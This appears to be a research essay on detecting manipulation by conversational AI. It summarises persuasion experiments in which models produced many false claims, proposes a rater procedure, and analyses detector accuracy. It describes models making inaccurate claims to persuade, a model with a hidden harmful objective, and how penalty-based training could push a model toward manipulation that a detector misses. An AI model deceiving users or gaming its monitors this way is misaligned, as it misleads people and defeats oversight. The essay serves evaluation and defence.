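In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues studied what makes language models persuasive. In three experiments, 76,977 people in the UK talked to models instructed to change their minds on one of 707 political issues. The researchers told the models to use one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values. Providing facts and evidence worked best, shifting opinions by 10.6 percentage points on average, compared with 8.3 when the models were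 told only to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to moral values did worse than this simple instruction. Strategies that led to more factual claims tended to be more persuasive.

Rational persuasion relies on facts, but some of the models' claims were false. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions produced 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. That is between six and seven false claims per conversation, compared with about one in the average condition.

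The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but wasn't significantly more persuasive. They also didn't find that inaccurate claims persuaded people better after controlling for the total number of claims. The inaccurate claims more likely arose because a model trying to produce many facts runs short of true ones.

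El-Sayed and colleagues' full definition of manipulation can cover these conversations because it includes misrepresenting information, but the list of eight cues mostly can't. A response with five false statistics about immigration contains no cue unless it also frightens, shames or maligns someone. An evaluator who counted only cues would therefore miss a common way for models to mislead people, one that accompanies the most persuasive strategy in these experiments.

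*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The models were more persuasive than every human group, including elite debaters and professional fundraisers. A model's replies averaged 294 words, against 54 for the debaters, and it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims, and its advantage over debaters who had trained against it disappeared.

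Across the 13 groups in two of these experiments, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. The groups differed in other ways too, so this doesn't prove that the quantity of claims changed people's minds. But listeners were bad at noticing errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with how far listeners thought it had lied or made things up. When the researchers contacted participants again, typically ten months later, the models' average effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9.

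Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three reasons why making more claims might persuade people more. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that a particular listener finds convincing, or people may treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. This last would be a heuristic, and the ecological approach helps explain why it makes sense and how it fails.

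A person who can instantly give ten facts in support of a claim has usually studied the subject, and true claims usually have more facts in their favour. Suppose, with invented figures, that human speakers can produce ten apparent facts for 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. By Bayes' rule, hearing ten facts should raise a listener's confidence from 0.5 to 0.80. A language model might be able to do so for 95% of true claims and 90% of false ones, so hearing ten facts from it should raise the listener's confidence only to about 0.51. A listener who responds to the model as he would to a person will therefore be overconfident, even though his rule is sensible when applied to people.

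*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) finds that models can persuade people of conspiracy theories. It also considers a more hopeful possibility, that models will be better at arguing for true claims because more and stronger evidence supports them. But that evidence doesn't protect people much if apparent evidence for a falsehood is just as easy to produce.

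A message with thirty facts may be informative rather than manipulative if every claim is true and the selection is fair. To tell which it is, a rater has to check the facts and find out what the model left out, which takes much longer than spotting an appeal to fear.

### A procedure for raters

The repaired test can be turned into a procedure with five steps:

1. Identify the cue. The rater writes down what the message relies on and what the reader will probably take it to indicate. This includes ordinary factual claims and the impression made by a large number of them, as well as deadlines, majorities and experts.
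2. Check its truth. The rater looks for the expert, the study or the sales figures behind the cue.
3. Check its relevance. The rater looks for evidence of how reliable the cue is for people in the reader's position.
4. Check the selection. The rater looks at the instructions, the search record and the discarded results, if the developer has kept them.
5. Record the uncertainty. For each question the rater enters "pass", "fail" or "can't tell", estimates the probability that the message misleads, and notes what evidence would settle the matter.

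Suppose an energy company's chatbot tells a customer, "Three in four of your neighbours are on this tariff, and the offer ends on Friday." The company's records show that 76% of the neighbours are on the tariff, but that it enrolled most of them automatically when their old contracts ran out. The figure passes on truth but fails on relevance, because the customer will assume that his neighbours chose the tariff. The deadline also passes on truth but fails on relevance, because he seems to lose the offer by waiting, when an identical one begins on Saturday. The developer kept no record of which other comparisons the chatbot considered, so the rater enters "can't tell" for selection and asks for the records.

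One serious failure should be enough to mark the message as misleading. If raters averaged the answers instead, a chatbot could offset one false claim with ten true ones.

Honest raters will disagree most on the last two steps. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, language models made false statements in 51% of conversations and true but misleading statements in 37%. Human and AI judges agreed less about misleading statements than about any other category. This is a good reason to allow "can't tell" as an answer, since raters who must choose between yes and no will often guess, and readers won't be able to tell this from the final figures.

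Nagging offers no cue to check, so raters should record it separately. Otherwise a pass on all three questions could count as approval.

### What a second check gains and loses

The full procedure is slow, so a developer would probably use an automatic detector first and apply the procedure only to the messages it flags. In an invented example, 20 of 100 messages are manipulative and 80 are honest. The detector looks for listed cues and flags 16 of the manipulative messages and 24 of the honest ones, such as true warnings and accurate majority figures.

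Raters then check the 40 flagged messages. They keep 90% of the flags on manipulative messages and remove 75% of the flags on honest ones. That leaves an average of 16 × 0.9 = 14.4 manipulative messages and 24 × 0.25 = 6 honest ones still flagged per batch.

| | Manipulative messages flagged, out of 20 | Honest messages flagged, out of 80 | Precision (share of flags that are right) | Recall (share of manipulative messages found) |
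|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 16 | 24 | 16 / 40 = 40% | 16 / 20 = 80% |
| Detector and second check | 14.4 | 6 | 14.4 / 20.4 ≈ 71% | 14.4 / 20 = 72% |

The second check removes most of the false alarms, but also a few correct flags. It can't recover the 4 manipulative messages that the detector missed, because it covers only flagged messages. To estimate how many manipulative messages the detector misses, raters could also apply the procedure to a random sample of the unflagged messages. A sample of 15 of the 60 unflagged messages would contain one manipulative message on average. Such samples also offer the best chance of finding messages that mislead through apparent facts.

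The result depends heavily on how accurate the raters are. If they removed only half of the flags on honest messages, precision would be about 55%. It depends even more on how common manipulation is. Suppose only 20 messages in 1,000 are manipulative, and the detector and raters perform as before. The detector would flag 16 manipulative messages and 294 honest ones, a precision of about 5%. After the raters' check, 14.4 manipulative and 73.5 honest messages would remain, raising precision to only about 16%. A system that works well on a test set where manipulation is common could therefore produce mostly false alarms in ordinary use.

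### Using ratings as a training penalty

When a developer only monitors a model, a false alarm wastes a rater's time. If the developer subtracts points for each flag during training, the same mistake changes how the model behaves.

Suppose each flag takes 10 points off an assistant's score. The assistant can add an honest warning to its answer, which gains 2 points because some users appreciate it. The warning is as likely to be flagged as the average honest message in the example, and the answer would not be flagged without it. The detector alone flags 30% of honest messages, so adding the warning loses an average of 3 points to flags, and the assistant scores better by leaving it out. With the second check, the chance of a flag is 7.5% and the average loss is 0.75 points, so the assistant scores better by including the warning.

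Real warnings would probably do worse than this, because false alarms fall mostly on honest messages that mention dangers, deadlines, majorities or other people's mistakes. If the model stops sending such messages, the developer may see only a drop in the number of flags, which looks like an improvement.

If a detector misses some kinds of manipulation, training can favour those kinds. Suppose a false deadline gains the assistant 5 points in approval. The detector catches 80% of manipulative messages, so the penalty for the deadline averages 8 points, and training discourages it. But if a one-sided set of true facts also gains 5 points and the detector never flags it, the assistant keeps all 5. The 80% recall applies to messages the model produced *before* the penalty was introduced, and recall may be much lower afterwards.

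In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which reply would be most persuasive, then used it to choose among a model's possible replies. With the openly available models they tested, this made conversations more persuasive, increased the number of factual claims and reduced the share that were accurate by 2.2 percentage points. The experiment didn't penalise manipulative cues, but it suggests that if a developer rewarded persuasion and penalised only the eight cues, the model would still have an effective way to influence people, and some of what it told them would be false.

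Developers can reduce both problems by penalising only messages that fail the second check and by retesting the detector on fresh outputs after each round of training. They also have to decide how to treat messages rated "can't tell". Penalising all of them as failures would teach the model to avoid useful claims that raters find difficult, while ignoring them all would reward it for making claims that nobody can check. It might be better to reduce the penalty when the model shows where a claim came from and how much evidence it found on each side, since that information would help both raters and users.

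The balance between the errors should also depend on the product. For a health assistant, suppressing a true warning could be as dangerous as letting through a misleading one. For a chatbot that sells insurance, a developer might reasonably accept more false alarms, because customers lose less if it never mentions a deadline.

Another option is to show the ratings to users without changing the model. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, built a chat interface that identifies and explains manipulative tactics during the conversation. They tested it with 488 people who sought advice from a language model with a harmful hidden objective. Those who saw the explanations moved 78% less towards the model's objective than those who didn't.

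This is a large effect, but the labels may not account for all of it. The interface also revealed the model's hidden incentives, which is the kind of information needed to answer the question about selection. A user who learns that his adviser is secretly promoting something has good reason to discount the advice, whatever tactics the adviser uses.

The prototype labeled appeals to authority, among other tactics, so it might also label the honest health assistant's messages. Smith and colleagues recognize that warnings can make people distrust everything an AI tells them, but every participant in their experiment talked to a manipulative model, so greater distrust was always an improvement. To measure the harm from false alarms, researchers would have to give the same interface to people talking to an honest assistant and see how much good advice they reject.
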